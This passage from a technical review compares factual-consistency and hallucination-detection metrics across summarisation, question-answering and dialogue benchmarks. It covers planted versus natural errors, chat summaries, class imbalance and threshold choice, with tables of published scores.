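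Godbole and Jia also checked whether the extra rejections came from claims whose evidence lay in different chunks. For each claim, they compared its overlap with the whole document to its overlap with the best single chunk. When the best chunk had less overlap, the verifier changed its verdict from supported to unsupported in more than 10% of cases on 8 of 11 datasets. When the overlap was the same, verdicts changed in fewer than 10% of cases on 9 of the 11. Chunking is therefore especially harmful on datasets whose summaries combine distant parts of the source.

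Some of the clearest evidence on very long sources comes from question answering. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that language models wrote from texts of up to 94,000 characters. On sources under 1,000 characters, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B detected unfaithful answers slightly better than a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.725 against 0.712. Above 5,000 characters, Claude led by 0.621 to 0.504. F1 also depends on how common unfaithful answers are in each group, but that can't explain why the ranking reversed.

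### Older and newer summarisers

AggreFact, the collection behind AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum, contains summaries from models trained specifically to summarise, such as BART, T5 and Pegasus. Ramprasad and Wallace warn that results on these summaries may not hold for summaries from today's large language models, which make different kinds of error.

Part of RAGTruth also uses CNN/DailyMail articles, with summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so a rough comparison is possible. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, but they are a generation newer than BART. The table gives balanced accuracies that Godbole and Jia measured on the development sets.

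| Verifier | AggreFact-CNN (older summarisers) | RAGTruth, CNN/DailyMail (newer summarisers) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 65.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 62.3 | 78.3 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 59.6 | 77.6 |
| AlignScore | 52.6 | 75.9 |

The two best verifiers on the older summaries are the two worst on the newer ones. The datasets differ in claim length as well as in the age of the summarisers. LLM-AggreFact treats each AggreFact-CNN summary, about three sentences long, as one claim, but splits the RAGTruth summaries into sentences. Averaging scores over sentences can therefore hide a false sentence in AggreFact-CNN but not in RAGTruth, which probably explains much of AlignScore's improvement. AlignScore accepted 93.2% of the inconsistent summaries in AggreFact-CNN and only 37.4% of the unsupported sentences in RAGTruth.

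The order on AggreFact-CNN is also uncertain. The error rates imply that the development set has only 59 inconsistent summaries, so changing the verdict on one of them shifts balanced accuracy by 0.8 points. Three points separate the first verifier from the fourth.

### Natural and planted errors

Some datasets contain errors that a model or a person added on purpose. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the false answers on instruction. The answers in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ contain errors that models made while trying to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues tested the same six detectors on all three and measured F1 for detecting the faulty answers:

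| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Claude, optimised prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 |
| Claude, prompt with examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| Claude, basic prompt | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |

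SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. The Claude model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The fine-tuned model is nearly perfect on HaluEval but fifth of six on TRIVIA+, while Claude with the basic prompt goes from last to first. When Chen and colleagues mapped the texts using a language model's numerical representations, HaluEval's false answers formed a group apart from the correct ones, whereas natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. A detector trained on HaluEval can therefore learn to recognise GPT-3.5's deliberately false answers without checking the source carefully, much as the models in Utama and colleagues' test could guess labels without reading the article.

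Part of the drop in F1 comes from the mix of labels. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+, so labelling every answer as hallucinated would give an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. This 0.15 difference is less than half of the fine-tuned model's drop. These are all question-answering datasets, so the exact figures don't transfer to summaries, but summary metrics trained on artificial errors could have a similar drop.

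### Types of error

FRANK's creators also sorted errors by type, which the yes-or-no labels in TRUE leave out. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, adapted this typology to four basic kinds:

- a *predicate* error gets the action or event wrong;
- an *entity* error gets its subject or object wrong;
- a *circumstance* error gets the time, duration or place wrong;
- a *coreference* error uses a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing.

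The first three can each be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes seven types in all.

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, tested how ten metrics respond to different kinds of error. They took 500 human-written summaries from each of three collections, XSum, CNN/DailyMail and the chat summaries in SAMSum, and planted up to one, two or three errors in each. Some errors replaced names and other entities. Others changed pronouns, negated verbs or swapped adjectives for their opposites. These are average scores on XSum:

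| Metric | Original summary | Up to three entity errors | Up to three other errors | Unrelated summary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FEQA | 27.87 | 15.81 | 26.06 | 1.18 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.21 | 83.26 | 80.08 |
| ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap) | 10.61 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 5.44 |

When Gabriel and colleagues added entity errors to summaries, FEQA moved 45% of the way from the original summary's score to that of an unrelated one. Other errors moved it only 7%, which fits its focus on names and noun phrases. BERTScore responded weakly to both, moving about 15% for entity errors and 14% for the others. ROUGE-1 rose as non-entity errors increased. A question-answering metric like FEQA should therefore do better on a dataset full of wrong names than on a dataset full of wrong verbs.

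On real summaries, these differences were much harder to see. Gabriel and colleagues labelled the errors in 500 T5 summaries, 250 from XSum and 250 from SAMSum. A useful metric should have a negative correlation with the number of errors. FEQA's correlation was 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on SAMSum. BERTScore had the strongest correlation on XSum, at −0.17, but its correlation on SAMSum was 0.03.

Both had correlations of about −1 with the number of planted errors. That comparison exaggerates how much worse the metrics do on real errors, because the planted-error correlations use only three points, each an average over hundreds of summaries. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual summaries, which remain in the test on real system output. Still, FEQA's result on XSum shows that a metric can respond strongly to planted errors and be useless on a particular system's output.

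### Changing one detail at a time

BUMP contains 889 pairs of summaries that differ by a single error. Ma and colleagues gave crowdworkers human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries and asked them to introduce one error with as small an edit as possible. They specified the error type for 693 pairs and let the workers choose it for the other 196. They then checked every edit and corrected the error type where necessary. In one example, the article describes two drug seizures at sea, one worth more than $105 million and another in which French customs officials found nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. The edited summary changes the value from $105 million to $250 million.

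Ma and colleagues define *consistency* as the share of pairs in which the edited summary scores lower than the original. ROC AUC instead compares every original with every edited summary, including those from different articles. Suppose a metric gives two originals 0.9 and 0.5, and their edited versions 0.8 and 0.4. It orders both pairs correctly, but its ROC AUC is 0.75 because the first edited summary scores higher than the second original.

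In *BUMP*, BARTScore and CoCo, which compares a summary's probability with and without the relevant parts of the article, were the most consistent at scoring a faithful summary above an unfaithful version of it. Both had a poor ROC AUC, which measures how well a metric separates faithful from unfaithful summaries across articles. Falke and colleagues' re-ranking test compares summaries of the same article, while TRUE uses ROC AUC. Metrics can therefore rank differently on two datasets even when the datasets contain similar errors.

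ROC AUC ranged from 50% to 70% on BUMP, compared with 70% to 84% on existing datasets. Intrinsic errors, which reuse material from the article as the figure of 250 does, were especially hard to detect, so this result agrees with Godbole and Jia's finding about heavily copied claims.

BUMP's realism is also limited because summarisation models give its edited summaries a low probability, so they would rarely write such errors. Some of the original summaries may also contain errors. The consistency test remains valid because the edited version is still the worse of the two, but ROC AUC counts the faulty original as correct. Ma and colleagues left out XSum because its human-written summaries are often unfaithful.

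Ramprasad and Wallace also tested edits that should not change the score, including summaries that a GPT-4 model had reworded without altering their meaning. For comparison, they used inconsistent summaries that people had corrected with minimal changes. QuestEval scores barely changed after the corrections. Under several other metrics, adding an irrelevant sentence copied from the source raised the score about as much as a correction did, even though the original error was still there. Averaging over sentences can produce this effect. The bridge summary with the wrong month scored 0.505 under SummaC-ZS, and adding a copied third sentence that scored 0.97 would raise that to 0.66. Summarisers that copy a lot can therefore score higher without making fewer errors.

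MiniCheck was sensitive to harmless negation. Its score often fell when a rewrite described someone as failing to realise the truth rather than holding a mistaken belief. The prompted GPT-4o-mini was best at distinguishing corrections from harmless changes, but knowledge from its training sometimes distorted its scores. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles with altered facts, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported but false one in 3.1% of cases. With the original articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. Its rank could therefore fall on sources that contradict its training.

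### Graded errors

*Can We Trust the Judges?* tests whether metrics can also measure how bad a text is. Its data contain five versions of each of 100 correct answers to questions people typed into Google. One version is a faithful paraphrase, and the other four have progressively more errors. For example, one answer says that the United States adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776. The first version with errors changes the day to August 5, the second also changes the year to 1781, and the last also says the colonies had been under Spanish rule.

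A perfect metric would have a Kendall's τ of −1 between its scores and the error level. RAGAS, which splits answers into single claims and checks each one, reached −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. Six open models that rated whole answers ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. The best of these, Llama 3.3 70B, improved from −0.86 to −0.94 when it only split the answers into claims and an entailment model checked them.

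This result depends partly on how the test defines quality. RAGAS's score reflects the share of claims that match the source, and each level of the graded data makes more of those claims wrong. The same scoring method can rank first on graded data but do poorly on yes-or-no labels, because averaging hides single errors.

One check suggests that the graded errors are fairly realistic. Two evaluators blindly compared automatic and expert versions of 80 altered answers and had no clear joint preference in 82.5% of cases. However, their agreement with each other was low, with a Cohen's κ of 0.11, where 0 is chance level. Some edits also changed side details but left the answer to the question intact. The results are only indirect evidence about how current verifiers would rank on summaries, because the experiments date from 2025 and the metrics compared each answer with a correct reference answer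 instead of a source document.

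## Why dialogue produces a different order

A metric can do well on chatbot replies and badly on summaries of conversations. CTC estimates whether the source supports each word of a text. In *TRUE*, it had the highest ROC AUC of any single metric on the Q² replies, at 85.3. In *ED-FAITH*, Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li (2022) applied CTC to summaries of chats, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings.

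### Three sets of replies

All three sets of replies in *TRUE* start from Wizard of Wikipedia, but their creators chose and labelled the texts differently.

| | BEGIN | Q² | DialFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | Two chatbots | Two chatbots | People (about two thirds) and programs |
| Unit | One sentence | Whole reply | Whole reply |
| Counted as inconsistent | Contradictions, hallucinations, off-topic and generic sentences | Replies that conflict with the passage or add to it | Claims that the evidence refutes or cannot settle |
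| Pure small talk | Inconsistent, if labelled generic | Mostly absent | Left out |

BEGIN's annotators gave each sentence one of five labels. "Entailment" and "contradiction" are the usual NLI labels, while "hallucination", "off-topic" and "generic" split the neutral class. *TRUE* counts only entailment as consistent. This fits poorly with its own definition, which disregards opinions and small talk. "That sounds fun!" makes no factual claim that could contradict the passage, but it would count as inconsistent because it is generic. The scores discussed here come from this version of BEGIN. A later version, described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), has about 12,000 replies from systems trained on three collections of conversations.

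Honovich and colleagues developed the Q² metric, and three of them labelled its dataset. They read replies from two chatbots, MemNet and dodecaDialogue, until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent ones from each. They looked for inconsistent replies that were coherent and challenging, and skipped consistent ones that were only chit-chat, such as "Hi, how are you?" They then labelled the other chatbot's reply in each of these conversations, which brought the total to 1,088 replies.

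*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is a test set for fact-checking conversations. Crowdworkers wrote some of the replies to fit a label chosen in advance. Programs made the others by negating a sentence, swapping a name, filling in deleted words or giving a chatbot the wrong passage. Crowdworkers then labelled every reply as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. They separately marked replies with no checkable fact, which *TRUE* leaves out.

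### Word overlap on BEGIN

The difference in word overlap that favours similarity measures on BEGIN is much smaller in the other two datasets:

| Dataset | Overlap, consistent | Overlap, inconsistent | ROC AUC of word overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEGIN | 0.553 | 0.207 | 86.4 |
| DialFact | 0.394 | 0.249 | 72.3 |
| Q² | 0.368 | 0.264 | 65.9 |

The median BEGIN sentence has 13 words and the median passage has 23. At those lengths, the average overlaps are about ten shared words for a consistent sentence and four for an inconsistent one. Off-topic and generic sentences share few words with the passage, so counting shared words gives them low scores, which is correct under BEGIN's labels. *TRUE* doesn't break the overlap down by label, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from these sentences.

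The Q² dataset has fewer easy cases like these. In one example, the passage says that Italian cuisine heavily influenced French cuisine, and the chatbot reverses the two, so its reply is wrong even though it uses nearly the same words. Overlap also depends on the chatbot. In the selected MemNet replies, it averaged 0.526 for consistent texts and 0.270 for inconsistent ones, compared with 0.426 and 0.299 for dodecaDialogue. A dataset made only of MemNet's replies would probably favour similarity measures more.

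Honovich and colleagues also scored randomly chosen replies, which contain more chit-chat. A random sample mixes consistent and inconsistent replies, so its average score should fall between the averages for those two groups. For dodecaDialogue, the random replies averaged 0.50 on the Q² metric, close to the midpoint between the inconsistent replies (0.24) and the consistent ones (0.70). On the overlap metric, they averaged 0.33, much nearer to the inconsistent replies (0.30) than to the consistent ones (0.43).

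Small talk seems to get low overlap scores but middling scores from Q². One reason is that Q² gives a default score of 0.5 to neutral replies that produce no usable questions. On BEGIN, a middling score for a generic sentence counts against the metric. These scores are averages from the original Q², and the larger version in *TRUE* may behave differently.

The advantage of similarity measures is smaller on BEGIN's separate test set. BERTScore still leads with 86.0, but SummaC-ZS is second with 84.2, and the ANLI metric moves ahead of BLEURT and QuestEval. Q² still does poorly, with 78.0.

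### Personal remarks

An entailment model can reject a correct reply because of a personal remark, like "I've never heard of stamps" in the reply about philately. In another example from *TRUE*, a reply correctly reports that therapy and a gradual increase in exercise can help in some cases, then ends "so I'm going to try that for now". SummaC-ZS and the ANLI metric both wrongly rejected this reply.

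*TRUE* removes purely personal replies from DialFact but keeps those that mix fact with opinion. One such reply in DialFact says that the musician Dave Grohl was part of Them Crooked Vultures, which the evidence supports, and adds, "It was not one of his best groups." The annotators labelled the reply supported. Of the six verifiers that Gupta and colleagues tested, four classified it as refuted and one as having too little evidence.

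Fact and opinion are also hard to tell apart. When annotators judged whether a reply contained a checkable fact, their agreement was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time" was one of the difficult cases.

A question-answering metric can ignore such remarks because it scores each question separately. For the philately reply, it might generate "What have I never heard of?" and "What does the word philately refer to?" Q² would drop the first question because its subject is "I", and the passage contains the right answer to the second.

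The filter checks only the question, though. One chatbot wrote, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The second sentence agrees with the passage, but Q² also generated the question "What is purple?" and compared "my favorite color" with the passage's definition. This was one of only two valid questions, so a faithful reply lost up to half of its score.

### How well this explains the scores

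If personal remarks matter, metrics that score a reply in smaller pieces should do better on mixed replies, because a remark then affects only part of the score. They should have no such advantage on BEGIN. Its texts are already single sentences, and a sentence containing only a personal remark doesn't follow from the passage, so rejecting it is usually correct there. The scores mostly fit:

| Metric | Unit it scores | BEGIN | Q² | DialFact |
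|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ANLI | Whole reply | 82.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| SummaC-ZS | Sentence | 82.0 | 77.4 | 84.1 |
| Q² | Question | 79.7 | 80.9 | 86.1 |
| CTC | Word | 77.9 | 85.3 | 83.5 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, scores fall on BEGIN and rise on the Q² dataset. DialFact follows the same pattern as the Q² dataset, except for CTC. The metrics also differ in size and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the unit. But CTC doesn't use question answering and still scores higher than Q² on Q²'s own dataset, so question answering isn't essential for handling replies well.

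QuestEval's scores support the same idea. QuestEval averages almost 15 points below ANLI on the five summarisation datasets, but it trails by half a point or less on the Q² dataset and DialFact, even though its models are far smaller.

Q² beats ANLI by 8.4 points on DialFact, where the claims are conversational. ANLI beats Q² by 4.8 points on FEVER and 6.9 on VitaminC, where the claims are short and formal. All three datasets use Wikipedia passages, so the passages alone can't explain Q²'s good results.

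The same team developed the Q² metric and the Q² dataset, which may have given the metric an advantage. It failed to produce a valid question for only 6% to 8% of the replies the team selected, compared with about 20% of random ones. However, the metric's lead over ANLI is almost the same on the Q² dataset (8.2 points) as on DialFact, which another team built. The Q² dataset, DialFact and BEGIN all come from Wizard of Wikipedia, so familiarity with that material can't explain why the metric does well on the first two and poorly on BEGIN.

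Personal remarks explain only part of the difference. Honovich and colleagues also tested Q² on Dialogue NLI, which asks whether a speaker's statements fit that speaker's persona or earlier remarks. For example, "I have a dog" followed by "I do not have a dog" is a contradiction. Because this dataset tests personal statements, they switched off the filter for "I" and "my". Q² was still right in 74.5% of cases, against 67.4% for its entailment model alone. Something else about comparing separate answers must therefore help, at least with the small entailment model used in the original version.

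DialFact also puts entailment metrics at a disadvantage. For each conversation, Gupta and colleagues kept the four automatically generated replies that most confused a group of existing models, including a dialogue NLI model and a verifier trained on VitaminC. Even their own verifier, which was not in that group, was 63.9% accurate on the automatic replies and 74.2% on the human-written ones. The selection may therefore lower ANLI's score more than Q²'s, but it can't affect the human-written texts, which make up two thirds of the DialFact data in *TRUE*.

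Pronouns are a problem for both kinds of metric. According to *BiCon-Gate* (2026), 39.7% of the claims in DialFact's validation set contain at least one. *TRUE* gives the metrics only the reply and the passage, so they can't use the conversation to identify who "he" is. For a reply such as "he won an album of his own in 2015", Q² often generates questions that fail its filter. Leaving out the conversation may not reduce accuracy much, though. When Gupta and colleagues gave their verifier the correct evidence, its accuracy was 69.2% with the previous two turns and 68.1% without them.

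### Summaries of conversations

When the source is a conversation, the difficulties are in the source text itself. News articles describe events in the third person, while speakers in a chat say "I" and "you", leave sentences unfinished and rely on what someone else has just said. *Taxonomy of Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that about 72% of the mentions of people and things in conversations refer back to earlier ones. Models trained to resolve such references in ordinary text perform much worse on dialogue.

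Speakers also change their minds. In an example from Jia and colleagues, Jake first says he can't make a reunion and later agrees to come. A metric that uses the best-matching part of the source, as SummaC-ZS does, could score a summary that says Jake isn't coming as supported.

A chat from SAMSum, a collection of messenger-style conversations, shows how one fact can depend on several turns. Hannah asks Amanda for Betty's number, and Amanda tells her to ask Larry. Hannah writes "I'd rather you texted him", Amanda replies "Just text him", and Hannah gives in with "Alright". A reader needs all three messages to know that Hannah will text Larry. Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, show a summary by BART with three sentences:

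- Hannah and Amanda are looking for Betty's number.
- Larry called Betty the last time they were at the park.
- Amanda will text him.

AlignScore gave the summary 0.766, even though its first and last sentences are wrong. The human-written summary got 0.907, so AlignScore ranked the two correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept both.

SAMSum conversations average 94 tokens, and those in DialogSum, a similar collection, average 131. The news articles in SummEval are longer, with a median of 367, so length doesn't explain these difficulties.

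### Metrics moved from news to chats

Huang and colleagues tested metrics on summaries of SAMSum chats. Six systems had produced the summaries, and people had rated their faithfulness from 1 to 10. CTC's correlation with human judgements was 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail news summaries and 0.12 on the chat summaries. BARTScore's was 0.38 and 0.18, so it ranked below CTC on news but above it on chats.

Without extra training, BERTScore did better than both on the chats, at 0.30, and even ROUGE-2 reached 0.26. These two compared each summary with a human-written one instead of the conversation, so they didn't have to interpret chat messages. But they need a reference summary, which a developer checking new output usually doesn't have.

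BARTScore does poorly on dialogue partly because the language differs from its training data. Training it on Reddit conversations with automatically written summaries raised its correlation from 0.18 to 0.27, and training it on SAMSum raised it to 0.33. Adding deliberately false summaries raised it to 0.34. Training CTC on the same kinds of conversation lowered its correlation, to 0.06 and 0.07. CTC generates its own false examples for training, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the examples it generates from dialogue are poor.

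### AlignScore and FacEval

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues compared three metrics on several sets of chat summaries. G-Eval prompts GPT-4 to rate each summary, and UniEval is a trained model that rates several aspects of quality. The table gives Spearman correlations with human yes-or-no labels.

| Dataset | AlignScore | G-Eval | UniEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiaSumFact, single sentences | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
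| DiaSumFact, whole summaries | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| GO FIGURE, SAMSum summaries | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| FacEval | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The metrics rank in the same order in every row, but the gap between the first two varies. On DiaSumFact's single sentences, AlignScore is about as good as a GPT-4 prompt. On FacEval, AlignScore is close to useless, while G-Eval works about as well as it does on DiaSumFact. The GO FIGURE row also shows progress, since FEQA and BERTScore had correlations near zero with the number of errors in SAMSum summaries.

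In *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) created DiaSumFact by labelling the types of error in each summary sentence. Two leading detectors had a macro F1 of only about 0.25 across six error classes. The 2024 comparison is easier because the metric only has to separate sentences with errors from those without.

For the single-sentence row, Zhu and colleagues also excluded sentences with coreference errors or wrong links between statements. The many pronouns and replies in a conversation make these errors likely, so the 0.52 may overstate AlignScore's performance. Researchers can study the two types separately in *Reference Matters* (2023), a larger collection whose annotators marked both in 4,000 summaries of SAMSum and DialogSum conversations.

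Zhu and colleagues leave AlignScore's failure on FacEval for future work. FacEval comes from *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022), which includes a multiple-choice test for summarisers. The answer options were made by applying rules to human-written summaries and to paraphrases produced by translating those summaries into another language and back. Small changes like these could be hard for AlignScore, which has trouble with altered names. But the 2024 comparison doesn't specify which FacEval summaries make up its 750 pairs, so this is only a guess.

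### Interviews and meetings

SAMSum and DialogSum contain short everyday chats, and Zhu and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for meetings or television interviews. TofuEval covers both of these settings, and results for current verifiers are available because it is part of LLM-AggreFact.

All six systems in Hobbs and Hinson's November 2026 comparison scored 5.5 to 9.2 points higher on TofuEval's council meetings than on its interviews. Their interview scores, 72.4 to 75.3, were still above their scores on the CNN/DailyMail summaries in AggreFact, 63.9 to 67.8. So conversations aren't always harder than news for current verifiers, although AggreFact-CNN tests whole summaries and TofuEval tests single sentences.

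The six systems' rankings on interviews and meetings correlate at 0.49 with each other, but each correlates negatively with both AggreFact news rankings. This may reflect a real difference between news and conversation, but six systems are too few to establish it.

The verifiers that Tamber and colleagues tested in 2025 had more varied scores. Among the six discussed earlier, o3-mini-high ranked first on AggreFact's news summaries and fourth on the meeting summaries, while Qwen-2.5 72B ranked fourth on the news and first on the meetings. Qwen trailed o3-mini-high by 4.2 points on the news summaries and led it by 7.8 on the meetings.

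## How class imbalance and thresholds distort reported accuracy

In SummEval, 81.6% of the summaries are consistent, so a program that labels every summary "consistent" without reading it achieves that accuracy. In MNBM, only 10.2% are consistent, so labelling every summary "inconsistent" is 89.8% accurate. These constant answers are more accurate than every metric in *TRUE*, where the ensemble has the highest accuracy on both datasets, with 79.4% on SummEval and 69.6% on MNBM.

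The metrics are still more useful than a program that always gives the same answer, since one that accepts everything never finds an error. Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the other.

### The same two metrics on two datasets

Suppose metric A has a recall of 70% on consistent texts and 80% on inconsistent ones, while metric B has recalls of 90% and 50%. The table applies these recalls to the class shares of SummEval and MNBM.

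| | A on SummEval | B on SummEval | A on MNBM | B on MNBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 71.8% | 82.6% | 79.0% | 54.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Share of "inconsistent" verdicts that are right | 38% | 53% | 96% | 98% |

B is almost 11 points more accurate than A on SummEval, but A is 25 points more accurate on MNBM, although neither metric has changed. Accuracy weights a metric's recall on each class by that class's share of the texts. SummEval therefore favours B, which has higher recall on consistent texts, and MNBM favours A, which has higher recall on inconsistent ones. The two metrics would tie on a dataset with 60% consistent texts.

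How often a flag (a verdict of "inconsistent") is right also depends on the class shares. In 1,000 summaries with SummEval's mix, A flags 147 of the 184 inconsistent summaries but also 245 of the 816 consistent ones, so only 38% of its flags are right. With MNBM's mix, it flags 718 inconsistent summaries and 31 consistent ones, so 96% are right. A developer who deleted every flagged summary would lose 30% of the consistent ones with either mix.

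The same thing happens with real verifiers. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has a balanced accuracy of 78.0% on RAGTruth-MARCO, the part of RAGTruth with answers based on retrieved passages. But people labelled at most 8.4% of any system's claims as unsupported, and the verifier rejects 18.8% of the supported ones. These rates, from Godbole and Jia, imply that only about one in five of the claims it rejects is unsupported.

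### What the other scores repair

Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for the SummaC benchmark because the share of consistent summaries in its six datasets ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. A metric that labels every text the same way gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the share of consistent texts. Balanced accuracy also gives A and B the same scores on both datasets, but it doesn't show that A mostly errs by rejecting consistent texts and B by accepting inconsistent ones.

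Macro F1 also penalises constant answers, which would get 0.45 on SummEval and 0.47 on MNBM. But it depends on precision, which changes with the class shares. In the table, macro F1 reverses the order of A and B just as accuracy does, and B's macro F1 on MNBM is no higher than the constant answer's. F1 for a single class can mislead even more. On SummEval, "always consistent" has an F1 of 0.90 on consistent texts, higher than A or B, and 0 on inconsistent ones. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, criticise accuracy, precision and F1 for being sensitive to class imbalance and to the choice of positive class.

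ROC AUC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the class shares. But it measures only how well a metric orders the texts within a dataset, so it can be high even when no single threshold works across datasets. Suppose a metric gives a consistent text 0.9 and an inconsistent one 0.7 on one dataset, and 0.5 and 0.3 on another. ROC AUC is perfect on each, but a threshold of 0.8 rejects both texts in the second dataset, and a threshold of 0.4 accepts both in the first. Pooling the four texts lowers ROC AUC to 0.75.

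In *TRUE*, some metrics rank differently on accuracy than on ROC AUC. On SummEval, SummaC-ZS leads Q² by 81.7 to 78.8 on ROC AUC but trails it by 75.0 to 77.3 on accuracy. On MNBM, the ANLI metric's lead over QuestEval shrinks from 12.6 points on ROC AUC to 0.6 on accuracy. *TRUE* computes accuracy at the threshold that maximises the geometric mean of the recalls on the two classes, which is zero if every example gets the same label. On the data used to choose it, a threshold that maximises accuracy would do at least as well as giving every example the same label, because the possible thresholds include ones that accept or reject every example.

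Correlation needs no threshold either, and it can rank the metrics in yet another order. On the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues, Fabbri and colleagues found that QuestEval correlated with human judgements at 0.45 and QAFactEval at 0.29. QAFactEval was slightly ahead on balanced accuracy, at 63.1 to 61.9. This may be partly because the correlations use graded human judgements, while balanced accuracy reduces them to yes or no.

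### One threshold or one per dataset

Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, so their results show how well a metric can do when the user has labelled examples of the same kind of text. A user with a new type of text and no labels has to guess the threshold.

Laban and colleagues didn't test a single threshold for all six datasets, but they reported ROC AUC, on which SummaC-Conv stayed first and SummaC-ZS second. The gap between SummaC-ZS and QuestEval narrowed from 2.7 points on balanced accuracy to 0.7 on ROC AUC. On FRANK, QuestEval was ahead of SummaC-Conv on balanced accuracy (82.1 to 81.6), though not significantly, and behind it on ROC AUC (87.9 to 88.4).

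The AggreFact collection provides a more direct test. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine datasets of news summaries and grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. For each metric, they then compared separate thresholds for every dataset and age group with a single threshold. These are balanced accuracies on summaries from BART, T5 and Pegasus, the newest group:

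| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, separate | CNN/DailyMail, single | XSum, separate | XSum, single |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3 | 61.0 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| QuestEval | 63.7 | 70.2 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 | 63.9 |
| DAE | 59.4 | 65.4 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
| ChatGPT, asked for yes or no | 66.2 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 62.7 |

On XSum, the single threshold lowered the scores of most of the trained metrics by two to three points and left their order unchanged. On CNN/DailyMail, SummaC-Conv fell from first place to last among the trained metrics, while QuestEval rose to first.

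Thresholds can't explain all of the change on CNN/DailyMail, because ChatGPT gave yes-or-no answers without a threshold and still lost almost ten points. It probably lost them because the first column is a weighted average of separate scores for four small datasets, while the second is calculated over all the summaries as one set.

One of those small datasets, with 34 recent summaries from Polytope, shows how unstable the separate scores can be. The metrics' scores on it are all multiples of 1/34, which implies that every summary has the same label and that balanced accuracy is just the recall on that class. SummaC-ZS scores 97.1 and QuestEval 17.6. The validation set used to choose the threshold also had only 34 summaries, so the choice was partly luck.

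Tang and colleagues found that, for every metric and age group, the best threshold was higher on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum. XSum summaries rephrase more, so even correct ones get low scores, whereas CNN/DailyMail summaries copy heavily, so a small drop in score may indicate an error. Using a single threshold for both collections therefore lowers accuracy, especially for metrics whose scores shift more between them.

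### Similar scores, different flags

Godbole and Jia compared five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact to examine what balanced accuracy misses. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, giving the benchmark 14 datasets in total. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo had similar average balanced accuracies but often flagged different claims.

Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between the two verifiers by dividing the number of claims both flagged by the number at least one flagged. For example, if each flagged 20 claims and 12 were the same, the overlap would be 12/28, or 43%. The actual overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. It was lower where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported. On such datasets, false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags, and the two verifiers may raise different ones. A developer studying a system's mistakes could therefore see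 quite different mistakes depending on the verifier.

The verifiers can also reach the same score through different recalls. On ExpertQA, their balanced accuracies were 60.8% and 60.0%:

| Verifier | Recall on consistent texts | Recall on inconsistent texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 53.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2% | 66.8% |

If 80% of claims were supported, as in ExpertQA's test portion, these recalls would give accuracies of 65% for GPT-4 Turbo and 56% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. GPT-4 Turbo would suit a user who wants to keep good answers, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would suit one who wants to catch bad answers. Godbole and Jia therefore recommend reporting both recalls.

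### Estimating a system's error rate

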